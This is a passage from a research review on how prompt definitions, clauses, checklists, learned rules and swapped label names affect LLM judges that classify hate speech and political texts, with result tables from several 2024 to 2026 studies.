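| Measuring Hate Speech, Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
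| Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition beat the prompt with no definition in only four of the nine rows, even though it is the closest thing to the rule behind the labels and so should have an advantage. On HateCheck, it lowered Llama-3's score by eight points. Mistral gained six points on Learning from the Worst from a definition that listed characteristics, described consequences and mentioned implicit hate, but on real posts it did no better with these additions than with no definition. Flan-T5 gained a little from definitions on every dataset.

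The last column somewhat overstates the gains because it shows the best of 17 definitions, chosen on the same texts that produced the scores. Some of the smaller gains are probably luck. A definition's length did not consistently predict how well it worked. On HateCheck, the correlation between length and macro-F1 in the first step was −0.96 for Mistral and +0.62 for Flan-T5.

Llama-3 may have done so well on HateCheck without a definition because it had seen the dataset in training, as Melis and colleagues suspect, but the kinds of errors it made suggest another reason.

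### What a single clause does

HateCheck labels each sentence by type, so researchers can see which errors a clause in a definition adds or removes. The most relevant sentences here are harmless ones that look hateful, such as insults aimed at an individual or sentences that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and hateful ones phrased indirectly, such as a warning never to trust a word that women say.

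The exception clause stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even if they are offensive. The implicit-hate clause stated that hate speech can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The table gives the share of sentences that each model got wrong. All the definitions in the table also list protected characteristics.

| Definition | Llama-3, harmless but looks hateful | Llama-3, indirect hate | Mistral, harmless but looks hateful | Mistral, indirect hate |
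|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 1.7% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| With implicit-hate clause | 67.2% | 0.4% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| With exception clause | 53.9% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| With both clauses | 60.3% | 1.6% | 26.0% | 21.8% |

Llama-3 already caught nearly all the indirect hate without a definition, so a clause telling it to look for more mostly produced false alarms. Adding definitions generally made this model flag more, which is enough to explain the drop in its HateCheck score. The exception clause led to fewer false alarms than the other definitions, but Llama-3 still made fewer with no definition.

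For Mistral, each clause reduced the errors it was written to prevent. The exception clause led to the fewest false alarms, and the implicit-hate clause led to the fewest missed cases. Melis and colleagues conclude that adding an element to a definition to address one kind of text improves performance on that kind.

Results for misspelled hate speech, such as "h4te" for "hate", complicate this conclusion. Mistral missed 29.2% of it with the exception clause and 19.8% with the implicit-hate clause, although neither clause mentions spelling. Llama-3 missed 5.8% and 2.8%, respectively. So the clauses seem to have changed how likely the models were to flag content in general, as well as the content the clauses describe. A moderator who adds an exception should therefore check whether the model now misses hate that the exception doesn't cover.

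Some errors persisted under every definition. Averaged over all the prompts, Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. None of the built definitions had an exception for quotation, so the experiment did not test whether one would have helped.

### Separating scope from wording

Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the definition that comes with the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and 70.7 with Melis and colleagues' base definition, although by their analysis the two contain the same elements in different words. That difference is bigger than the one made by any single extension of the base definition for that model and dataset. A different verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model applied a new rule.

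Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, propose a control for this. They have a model label the same texts with two competing definitions, then with two wordings of one definition, and compare how many labels change. For any two prompts A and B,

d(A, B) = texts with different labels under A and B / texts labelled under both.

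Definition sensitivity is the average of d over all pairs of competing definitions. The paraphrase floor is the average of d over all pairs of wordings that keep the same rules. If definition sensitivity is well above the paraphrase floor, the change in rules changed some of the labels. If the two are close, the labels probably reflect the prior concept the model learned in training.

In one of the study's political texts, about a dozen people protested outside a school to ask a board member to resign. One published definition of a protest requires three participants and another requires 50. As the researchers wanted, all three models counted the event under the first definition and excluded it under the second, citing the minimum of 50.

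For hate speech, Mamaev and colleagues used four definitions from well-known research datasets (six pairs) and three wordings of one of those definitions (three pairs). The models labelled 600 texts drawn at random from a public dataset. They could label each text as hate speech, not hate speech, or lacking the information needed to decide.

| Model | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor | Share labelled hate speech, lowest and highest definition |
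|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% and 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% and 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% and 3.3% |

Competing definitions changed about twice as many labels as paraphrases did, a statistically significant difference for every model, but the effect looks tiny in absolute terms. Hate speech had the lowest sensitivity of the six concepts in the study, which also included terrorism and fake news.

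The figures are low largely because the models rarely flagged anything. If a model flags 0.3% of texts under one definition and 2.8% under another, its verdicts can differ on at most 3.1% of texts. But in a sample of 600, those shares are 2 texts and 17 for Gemma, and the counts for Sonnet are 4 and 20. A researcher who used Gemma to estimate how common hate speech is would therefore get an answer about eight times as high with one published definition as with another.

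The sampling also makes it hard to compare hate speech with protests, for which definition sensitivity was 39.5% to 47.1% and the floor 5.6% to 12.0%. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline protest texts, which raises sensitivity. Random sampling doesn't explain the whole gap, because sensitivity was 19.9% to 30.4% for the climate change texts, which they also drew at random. The models labelled 14% to 47% of those texts as contrarian, so there were many more labels to change.

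A moderation queue of user-reported posts probably has more borderline cases than a random sample, so changing the definition could change much more than 5% of the verdicts. The study has no such sample for hate speech.

The effect also varied between pairs of definitions, which the averages don't show. Switching between the two most similar hate speech definitions changed Sonnet's verdicts on 1.5% of the texts, about the same as the 1.4% that changed when a definition was only reworded. Switching between the two least similar changed 4.3% of Sonnet's verdicts and 7.0% of Qwen's.

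Neither measure shows which labels are correct or how a model would respond to a definition that contradicts its prior concept. Testing that response requires giving the model wrong or swapped definitions.

### Turning a definition into a procedure

Adding detail is one remedy for the mixed effects of a bare definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested this with the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Most of the illustrations that come with it are kinds of statements, not labelled posts, so this report treats them as part of the definition. Many governments and universities have adopted the definition, but critics object on free-speech grounds, mainly to the illustrations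 that concern Israel.

One test used 11,315 tweets that human raters had labelled by the IHRA definition of antisemitism, 17% of them as antisemitic. Eight openly available models judged the tweets with increasingly detailed prompts. The first prompt asked only whether the post was antisemitic. The second added the short definition, which left most models' F1 for antisemitic posts unchanged or slightly lower. Only QwQ 32B improved, by 0.03. The third added the definition's illustrations, which helped most models but made Llama 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Asking the models to think step by step had mixed results.

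What helped more consistently was a prompt that told the models how to apply the policy. It had five steps:

1. Break the post into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its illustrations.
5. Judge whether the author's stance toward Jews is favourable.

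Patel and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times per post on six of the models and took the majority verdict. The guided prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over the simpler step-by-step prompt. The best model, Llama 70B, reached 0.66, 0.09 more than with the policy alone. On an earlier version of the dataset it scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 other researchers had reported for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on about 22,000 texts. The guided prompt also nearly eliminated refusals by Llama 8B, which had sometimes treated the request as one to write antisemitic posts.

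Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The second, third and fifth steps helped all the models. Removing the fourth step, the only one that refers to the definition, seemed to improve most models' results. The useful part of the prompt was therefore general advice on reading a post, which would apply to many definitions. Patel and colleagues developed the steps for this task and tested them on one dataset, so it is unclear how well the steps would work elsewhere.

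The models still made some crude errors. All eight models flagged posts in which a typo for "likes" spelled a slur, and a post about a baseball player whose first name resembles the slur. They also flagged a post accusing Israel of genocide, though the dataset labels that post as not antisemitic.

Other disagreements may have arisen because the raters could look at images, links and replies, while the models saw only the text. For example, one post reports that a broadcaster fired a Palestinian journalist, and includes a link. The raters called it antisemitic, but none of the models did. In some such cases, the models' explanations included requests for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that the text alone wasn't enough.

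In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) split hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions based on the policies of platforms and international organizations, and never ask the model whether a post is hate speech. The questions cover targeting of a protected group, hostility towards that group, slurs, dehumanization, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, threats, incitement to violence, whether the speaker endorses the message, and whether members of the group would feel harmed. The model answers each question in a separate prompt, so a "yes" to the question about slurs can't directly influence the other answers.

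A decision tree, a small program that checks the answers one after another, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. For example, it may check first whether there is a protected target and then whether there is a threat. The tree learns from labelled posts which answers matter, so trees trained on datasets with different standards can give different verdicts for the same ten answers. A moderator can follow the tree's path to see why it flagged a post.

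Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with simply asking for a verdict, using eight models and five datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a random hateful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The checklist did better in 37 of the 40 comparisons, even though its decision tree was trained on datasets other than the one being tested. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 27B on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, where AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.802. All three losses were with Llama models, two of them with the smallest, which has one billion parameters.

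Each question also came with a short explanation and a few examples, and the tree had labelled training data. The plain prompt had none of these, so the whole gain should not be credited to splitting the definition. A fairer test would have given the plain prompt a full definition and the same number of examples.

Girón and colleagues trained the checklist and fine-tuned models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other four. The checklist had the higher average AUC on the unfamiliar datasets in only 8 of 24 comparisons. It usually lost less of its original performance than fine-tuning did, in line with the paper's emphasis on robustness, but it also started from a lower level. Fine-tuning had the higher average in all eight comparisons that used Measuring Hate Speech, the largest dataset, for training. The checklist had the higher average in five of the eight that used HateXplain.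 In the most extreme of these, the checklist averaged 0.901 on the other datasets, while the fine-tuned version of the same model dropped to 0.658.

### Correcting a definition from its errors

The guided steps and the ten questions came from people thinking about what a judge should look for. Additions to a definition can also be based on a model's mistakes. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, leave the official policy unchanged and add about ten learned rules, which they call a decision playbook. Their method, LEDGER, needs a few hundred labelled texts. One model analyses the errors a cheaper model makes with the policy alone and writes rules to correct them. The cheaper model then judges new texts with the policy and the rules in its prompt.

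The order of the rules matters. A rule written to catch missed hate speech may also match harmless posts with similar words. Within each section of the policy, the judge therefore checks exceptions first and violations second, and every rule includes a condition for when it doesn't apply. The judge also has to cite the rule it used. This lets the method count how many errors each rule fixes and how many correct verdicts it spoils. The change in accuracy is

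(errors fixed − correct verdicts spoiled) / number of texts.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified 500 HateXplain posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Adding the rules to the policy fixed 79 errors but made 37 correct verdicts wrong, raising accuracy by 8.4 points and macro-F1 from 58.9% to 68.4%. With the policy alone, the model overused the hate speech label, applying it to 40.9% of the 137 posts that mentioned a protected group but weren't hate speech. The rules reduced this to 16.8%. They also raised macro-F1 by 6.6 and 15.0 points on two other models that had played no part in writing them.

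Results on Social Bias Frames, a dataset of posts with implied stereotypes, were weaker. Macro-F1 on 350 posts rose from 69.5% to 73.7%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. With the rules, the judge called five of 27 harmless or merely offensive posts about protected groups hate speech (18.5%), up from two (7.4%). That is too few posts to establish that the rules caused harm, but the increase goes against the paper's general claim that the rules reduce such errors. The policy alone had mostly missed hate speech on this dataset, so the method generated more rules for catching it, which could be expected to increase false alarms.

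Some of the rules are also less reliable than they appear from the totals. In the HateXplain training data, the judge was wrong in 33 of the 63 cases where it cited one of the exceptions. The rule still helped overall, because it corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made only eight correct ones wrong. The other 25 of the 33 wrong verdicts were already wrong without the rule. A moderator would have trouble using a rule with that record to justify a decision to a user.

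Learned rules also reflect the habits of the people who labelled the training data. If the labellers were lenient about some group, the method will tend to write that leniency into the rules, even if the official policy doesn't allow it. This changes the definition the judge applies without changing the policy text.

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) address this problem by having a person find out why the model's answers differ from the labels before anyone changes the definition. They worked with political texts, not hate speech, and with codebooks, which are long definitions that human raters use to sort texts into categories. Their audit has five steps: find the weakest categories, see which ones the model confuses, read five to ten of the affected texts, revise the codebook if it caused the errors, and test the revision on new texts.

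The reading step separates four causes of disagreement between model and human labels. The model may have ignored a clear rule, the human label may be wrong or inconsistent, the codebook may be unclear, or the case may require a new decision about what the concept means. Only an unclear codebook leads to a revision. Under a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, for example, near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels. Tai and Li did not reword that category, because doing so would only have hidden the inconsistency.

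They revised the category "other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and the neighbouring category "assassination". The original assassination entry allowed the model to count any body with bullet wounds, while the new one required evidence that the killer had singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, even though its entry hadn't changed, because the model put fewer riots in "other". The average over all twelve categories barely changed.

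The second codebook sorted politicians' statements about European summits by whether the speaker claimed credit, shared it, shifted blame or only described events. It contained contradictory instructions about sentences with "must" or "should". Resolving the contradiction raised macro-F1 from 0.651 to 0.679 on 321 new statements.

That codebook also shows how much a written definition can leave out. The original raters, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Independent raters who had only the published text, as a model judge would, reached about 0.43.

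A revision that helps one model can hurt another. Tai and Li based their revisions on the errors of Llama 3.3 70B, then repeated the analysis with Gemma 4 31B. The changes to the violence codebook helped both models. For the summit statements, a different revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. Similarly, in the hate speech results, the same clause affected Llama-3 and Mistral differently. A team that switches to a new model should retest its definition, even if the policy hasn't changed.

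### Slurs whose meaning depends on the speaker

Some verdicts depend on facts that no definition can supply, such as who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection, while the same word from an outsider is an attack. Chance and Chang tested how models handle reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The test covered four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and, for comparison, Perspective API.

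Moderation systems' policies differ on whether reclaimed slurs are a violation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of personal characteristics, which doesn't cover friendly use of a slur within the group it targets. Google's ShieldGemma policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur could fall under either rule.

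Chance and Chang compared a basic prompt with one that explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use. The explanation could only influence systems that take their policy from the prompt, and even there it changed the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts. No system agreed reliably with the community raters, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation performed about the same as the others.

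The comparison is rough for some of the specialized systems, because they can't directly classify a slur as derogatory or not. Chance and Chang treated any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as a derogatory verdict, so a post flagged for sexual content would count too.

HateCheck also contains reclaimed slurs, and the three models in Melis and colleagues' experiment differed greatly in how they classified them. Averaged over all the prompts, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 71% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs, Flan-T5 48% and Mistral only 5%. Mistral missed 39% of the sentences with hateful slurs, compared with 5% for Llama-3, but it still distinguished the two uses better than Llama-3 did, at least in short sentences written to have a clear answer.

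Chance and Chang's raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, so they didn't have to work out the hardest part of the question. A moderator can write an exception for in-group use into the definition, but the text of a social media post often doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to the group.

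## Whether a judge follows the definition or its own concept

Even a complete definition can have little effect on a judge's verdict. Most posts get the same label under a model's prior concept of hate speech as under the prompt's definition, so a correct label usually doesn't show whether the model applied the definition. Agreement with human raters doesn't show this either, because a model can reach their labels through a feature that merely tends to accompany the concept, as Pita argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). To test whether models follow the definition, researchers have therefore given them deliberately wrong ones.

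### Small gains from definitions and examples

Casanova and colleagues had nine models, ranging from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, label 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets contain tweets, and the others contain game chat, comments on Fox News articles and forum comments. Each dataset has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Some prompts gave only the name of the task. Others added the dataset's definition, four random examples, both, or a definition from a different dataset.

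| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task name only | 80.3% |
| The dataset's own definition | 82.0% |
| Four examples | 81.5% |
| Definition and four examples | 81.6% |
| Definition from another dataset | 80.0% |

The right definition raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The paper's text gives 2.2 points, the average for the six models in its main statistical analysis. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.4 points, while Qwen 2.5 72B, the most accurate model without help, lost 1.1. Adding examples to the definition didn't raise accuracy further. Having a program called DSPy pick the examples from a pool of 100 labelled texts didn't help either. Accuracy was 80.2% with those examples and 81.5% with those examples plus the definition.

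### Fit between a model's concept and the definition

Casanova and colleagues suspected that a model does better when its prior concept already resembles the dataset's definition. To measure the resemblance, they asked each model to describe in its own words what content counts as, for example, toxic. A sentence encoder, which is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, converted the model's description into a vector *u* and the dataset's definition into a vector *v*. The fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

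fit = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

A fit of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The reported score, definition-specific familiarity, is the average fit over six encoders, whose results were largely consistent about which models fit which definitions.

Adding a second collection of Jigsaw comments as a sixth dataset gave 54 combinations of model and dataset. Across these, the correlation between fit and accuracy without help was 0.74, but much of that comes from differences between datasets. For the six main models, fit averaged 0.80 and accuracy 90% on one set of tweets, compared with 0.46 and 71% on the forum comments. The definition for the forum comments is a single sentence, so a model's longer description might have a low cosine similarity to it regardless of the model's concept.

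A partial correlation removes such differences by comparing each model only with other models on the same dataset. It was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), and it rose to 0.62 when the prompt had four examples. Memorization is unlikely to explain the correlation. Casanova and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each text and scored how well they reproduced the rest, and these scores had a slightly negative partial correlation with accuracy.

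Squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, so fit accounts for roughly a sixth of the remaining differences in accuracy between models. Some of that could be due to general ability, since a stronger model may both write descriptions that sound more like an expert's definition and label texts better. Comparing models within a dataset does not rule this out. The measure is still useful for a first selection of models because it takes only a few prompts and no labelled texts, though a small labelled sample would be better evidence.

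### Errors that survive a better prompt

Average accuracy hides how many individual errors a prompt corrects. For this, Casanova and colleagues use the rescue rate:

rescue rate = zero-shot errors that become correct / all zero-shot errors.

Prompts rescued 34.8% of zero-shot errors overall, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen to 44.2% for Mistral Small. They rescued 51.8% of errors when the model had given its zero-shot answer a confidence score between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% when the score was above 90%.

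Most of the prompts behind the 34.8% figure contained a wrong definition, although the paper's introduction presents it as the share of errors that definitions, examples or automated prompt refinement corrected. Mistral Small got 22% of 5,000 texts wrong without help, or about 1,100, but the table of rescue rates lists 8,536 for it. All nine models' counts are divisible by eight and are nearly eight times their numbers of errors, which matches the eight hand-written prompts that offered some kind of help: the right definition, the examples, both together, and five wrong definitions. The automatically refined prompts don't fit into this count. An appendix table for the second Jigsaw collection does include them, and its caption lists five wrong definitions among the conditions and describes the method as the same as in the main table.

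A moderator therefore can't use the 34.8% to work out how many errors the right definition would correct, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate. The right definition changed 11.3% of verdicts and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. With only two possible labels, every changed verdict is either a correction or a new error, so the definition corrected about 6.5 verdicts per 100 texts and made about 4.8 wrong. The models originally made 19.7 errors per 100 texts, so the right definition's rescue rate was about 33%.

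That is almost the same as the pooled figure, so the mixture of prompts barely distorts the number. But the mixture gives reason to doubt that the model now understands the errors that were rescued. Mistral Small's highest rescue rate, 73.7%, came from a wrong definition, a narrow one for hate speech on Twitter, which also spoiled 21.0% of the model's correct verdicts. A narrow definition makes a model flag fewer texts, so if most of the model's errors were false alarms, it rescues many of them whether or not it suits the dataset.

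A follow-up with six models gives cleaner evidence that errors persist, because it used no wrong definitions. Each model was given its earlier answers, then examples, the right definition and a request to reconsider, one after another. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors, and only 8.5% of those made with over 90% confidence. Including a model's wrong answer may have made it more likely to repeat that answer, so a fresh prompt might correct more errors.

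### Definitions from another dataset

The wrong definitions changed the models' behaviour. Two of the definitions are narrow and require an attack on someone's identity, two are of medium breadth and also cover ordinary insults, and two are broad enough to include sarcasm or rudeness. In the table below, the flagging and confidence columns cover all nine models. The accuracy columns average the published results of six models, and the last of these columns gives the six models' accuracy on the same datasets without a definition.

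| Wrong definition | Share flagged, compared with the true share | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy with no definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | −12.1 points | 88.1% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | −7.2 points | 90.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| GameTox toxicity (medium) | +0.5 points | 86.5% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| OLID offensive language (medium) | +5.1 points | 89.1% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
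| Perspective toxicity (broad) | +8.8 points | 85.0% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | +13.1 points | 88.5% | 76.6% | 79.6% |

Narrow definitions made the models flag too little content and broad ones too much, as expected if the models followed the definitions. Yet only the gaming definition clearly lowered accuracy. The GameTox definition raised accuracy by three points on datasets it was not written for, more than the matching definitions did on average.

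The last column is necessary because each definition was tested only on datasets other than its own. Casanova and colleagues report that the Fox News definition beat the right definitions, 82.6% to 82.0%, but only the average for the right definitions includes the Fox News comments, one of the hardest datasets. On the same datasets, the Fox News definition did about as well as no definition.

The paper's claim that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model also needs some qualification. It compares a 17-point range across definitions with a 5-point range across models, but the 17 points come from the Fox News comments alone, where accuracy was 61.6% with the gaming definition and 78.4% with the Twitter definition. On the other four datasets, the range across wrong definitions was 6 to 8 points.

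The model's confidence did not show whether it had been given a wrong definition. It averaged 87.0% without a definition, 88.1% with the right one and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues note that a model's confidence probably reflects its certainty under the instructions it was given, and a human rater with a clear but unsuitable rule could be just as certain. Moderators therefore cannot rely on a confidence threshold to catch an outdated policy in the prompt.

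These wrong definitions were also fairly close to the right ones, since all describe some kind of abusive text. The models answered with the dataset's own label, such as "toxic", even when the definition was headed "Hate Speech".

### Definitions under the wrong names

A swap test creates a sharper conflict by keeping all the definitions and label names but attaching each definition to a different name. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with three codebooks for political texts, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. In the protest codebook, for example, the definition of a march might appear under the name "RALLY". A judge that follows the codebook must then label a report of a march "RALLY".

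Category *j* normally has the name ℓ(*j*) and the definition *d*(*j*). The swapped codebook pairs *d*(*j*) with the name ℓ(π(*j*)), where π reshuffles the categories so that none keeps its original name. For a text from category *j*, the answer ℓ(π(*j*)) matches the definition and ℓ(*j*) matches the original label. The table shows how Mistral 7B answered, averaged over ten reshufflings of each codebook with 1,000 texts each.

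| Texts | Matches the definition | Matches the original label | Some other label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

A random guess among the eight protest labels would match the definition 12.5% of the time, so a match rate of 10.8% is no evidence that the model followed the definitions. The rates for the other two codebooks are only slightly above their chance levels of 8.3% and 2.0%.

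A model that departs from the definition does not always fall back on its prior concept. On the reports from Pakistan, about two thirds of the answers matched neither the definition nor the original label. The same model did much better with the ordinary codebook, so the swap often disrupted its labeling instead of returning it to the familiar meaning of the name. Larger size helped somewhat. In a smaller test with 200 texts and one reshuffling, Llama 3.3 70B matched the definition for 24.5% of the texts on protests and the same share of those on violence, but it never did so on manifestos, where it matched the original label 49.5% of the time.

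Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had earlier prepared these three datasets and included the swap in a set of seven behavioural tests. Four of the tests need no human labels, so a team can run them before paying for any. They check that a model

- uses only the permitted labels,
- can name the label for a definition copied from the codebook,
- can do the same for the codebook's own examples, and
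- gives the same answers when the categories come in a different order.

Mistral 7B and Llama 8B did well on all of these except the last. They could find a definition in the prompt when asked to, but both did worse on the reports from Pakistan when the label names were swapped or replaced with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". Halterman and Keith also read a sample of the answers. For a manifesto sentence that supported more education funding, Mistral chose the welfare label and offered education as an alternative, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education.

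*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) included hate speech in its test of swapped label definitions. For this it used the HateXplain dataset, which has three labels, so there is one correct way to pair the names with the definitions and five incorrect ways. It scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance.

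| Model | Right pairing | Average of the five wrong pairings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt. The table doesn't show whether this is true for hate speech, because the main text doesn't specify how they scored the swapped runs. If they used the original labels, GPT-4's 0.27 means that it mostly kept to the familiar meanings of the names, but if they used the labels that the swapped definitions call for, it mostly followed the definitions.

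Another experiment in the paper is easier to interpret because each category kept its own name and only the quality of the definitions varied. On HateXplain, GPT-4 scored 0.31 with incorrect definitions, 0.36 with slightly incorrect ones and 0.44 with correct ones. The other three models also did best with correct definitions. However, GPT-4 scored 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44 in the three HateXplain experiments that gave it correct definitions, so the variation between experiments is about as large as some of the effects.

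### Names without meaning

Neutral names remove the conflict, so they can show whether a model is able to use definitions at all. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on news reports about what one political actor did to another, using both neutral and swapped names. With the original names and definitions in the prompt, average accuracy was 61% to 64%, depending on the prompting method. The average F1 was 0.52 to 0.63 with neutral names but only 0.08 to 0.19 with swapped ones. Prompts with neutral names and examples but no definitions scored 0.15. So the definitions helped the models, as long as the names didn't contradict them. The scores for swapped names may be too low, because the instructions and some definitions still contained original names, which made the prompts inconsistent.

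A name can get in the way even when it is accurate. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, studied small models that choose among a user's options without writing any text. The user gives each option a name and a definition. Companies sell such models for content moderation, among other uses, though none of the tests here involved hate speech. On three standard language tasks, a model called LAYA had these accuracies:

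| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9% |
| Names only | 85.6% |
| Definitions under the letters A, B and so on | 79.7% |
| Neither | 56.9% |
| Definitions under each other's names | 13.6% |

LAYA could clearly read the definitions, since they were enough for 79.7% on their own. But they added nothing once the names were there.

Azizi and colleagues then built a task in which only the definitions contain the rule. The model had to decide whether to escalate a support ticket, following policies such as escalating when a customer on a certain plan asks for a refund. LAYA's accuracy rose from 74.2% when the options were called "escalate" and "hold" to 89.3% when they were called A and B. Two ordinary language models also improved, Qwen 2.5 7B from 78.9% to 90.9% and Mistral 7B from 72.3% to 87.7%.

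Mismatched names did not affect a rival system called VON because its software never shows the names to the model. When Azizi and colleagues edited the software to show them, VON's accuracy with mismatched names on the standard tasks dropped from 85.1% to 22.8%. They had not changed the model's weights, so showing the names must have caused the drop.

Neutral names lowered LAYA's score by about five points on the standard tasks, where the usual names are informative. A moderator has more to gain from neutral names if the policy departs from the ordinary meaning of "hateful" and the definition is complete enough to apply without an informative name. Azizi and colleagues suggest an easy check: ask the same question twice, with the same definitions but different option names. If the probabilities differ, the names are influencing the verdict.

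### Why verdicts still change with the definition

The swap results seem to conflict with evidence that verdicts respond to definitions. Casanova and colleagues' models flagged more under broad definitions than under narrow ones, and competing definitions of a protest changed many labels in Mamaev and colleagues' study. The results differ because the swap experiments treat the name of the defined concept differently from these two studies.

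Swapping labels requires a model to write "RALLY" for something that is not a rally, so the label's ordinary meaning and its definition give different answers for every text. Competing definitions of "protest" each describe something people could reasonably call a protest. They agree with the ordinary meaning in clear cases and are needed only to decide the doubtful ones. A model can easily apply a minimum of 50 participants and still fail to label a march "RALLY" when the labels are swapped.

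| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competing definitions under one name | Whether a change of rules changes verdicts | Whether the right verdicts changed, or the model just flagged more or less |
| Definition from another dataset | Whether an unsuitable rule shifts verdicts or lowers confidence | Whether the new verdicts are correct under the new rule, because the old labels remain the standard |
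| Swapped definitions | Whether a definition can override a familiar name | Whether the model would accept a new boundary for that name |
| Neutral names | Whether the definitions are sufficient on their own | How much the model uses them next to a real name |

In most policy changes, as in the first row, the platform adds an exception or a new protected group, and "hateful" keeps roughly the same meaning. Low scores in swap tests are more relevant to policies that use a familiar word in an unusual way, such as a definition of hate speech that excludes all attacks on men. They don't show that adding an exception or a group is pointless.

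One of Halterman and Keith's tests comes closer to what a moderator needs to know. It adds a rule to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and adds a remark about elephants to the text. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the remark are present. It passes only if it answers correctly for all four combinations of codebook (original or modified) and text (original or modified). The category's name stays the same, and the tester knows exactly which verdicts should change. Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, small models from 2023 and 2024, both did poorly, though current models may well do better. The same test would work for hate speech with a more natural exception, such as one for quotations.

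### Fine-tuning on the old labels

If a model doesn't follow a codebook well enough, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on texts that people have already labelled. Halterman and Keith did this with about 21,000 reports from Pakistan and raised Mistral's weighted F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each label according to how common the label is.)

Mishra and colleagues checked whether models fine-tuned in this way follow definitions better. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the swap test. In all six cases, weighted F1 with the ordinary codebook improved, and the share of swap-test answers that matched the original label rose by 5 to 29 points. The share that matched the definition fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on protests and rose reliably only once, by 2 points for Llama on manifestos.

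This result is expected, because every text in the training data came with its original label, so training never rewarded a model for following a changed definition. It still matters for platforms that fine-tune a judge on past decisions and later edit the policy in the prompt. The judge may keep applying the old policy while its accuracy on old test data remains very high. The swap test doesn't show how a fine-tuned judge would handle a small change to a rule, which is more common.

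### Retrieved examples as a vote

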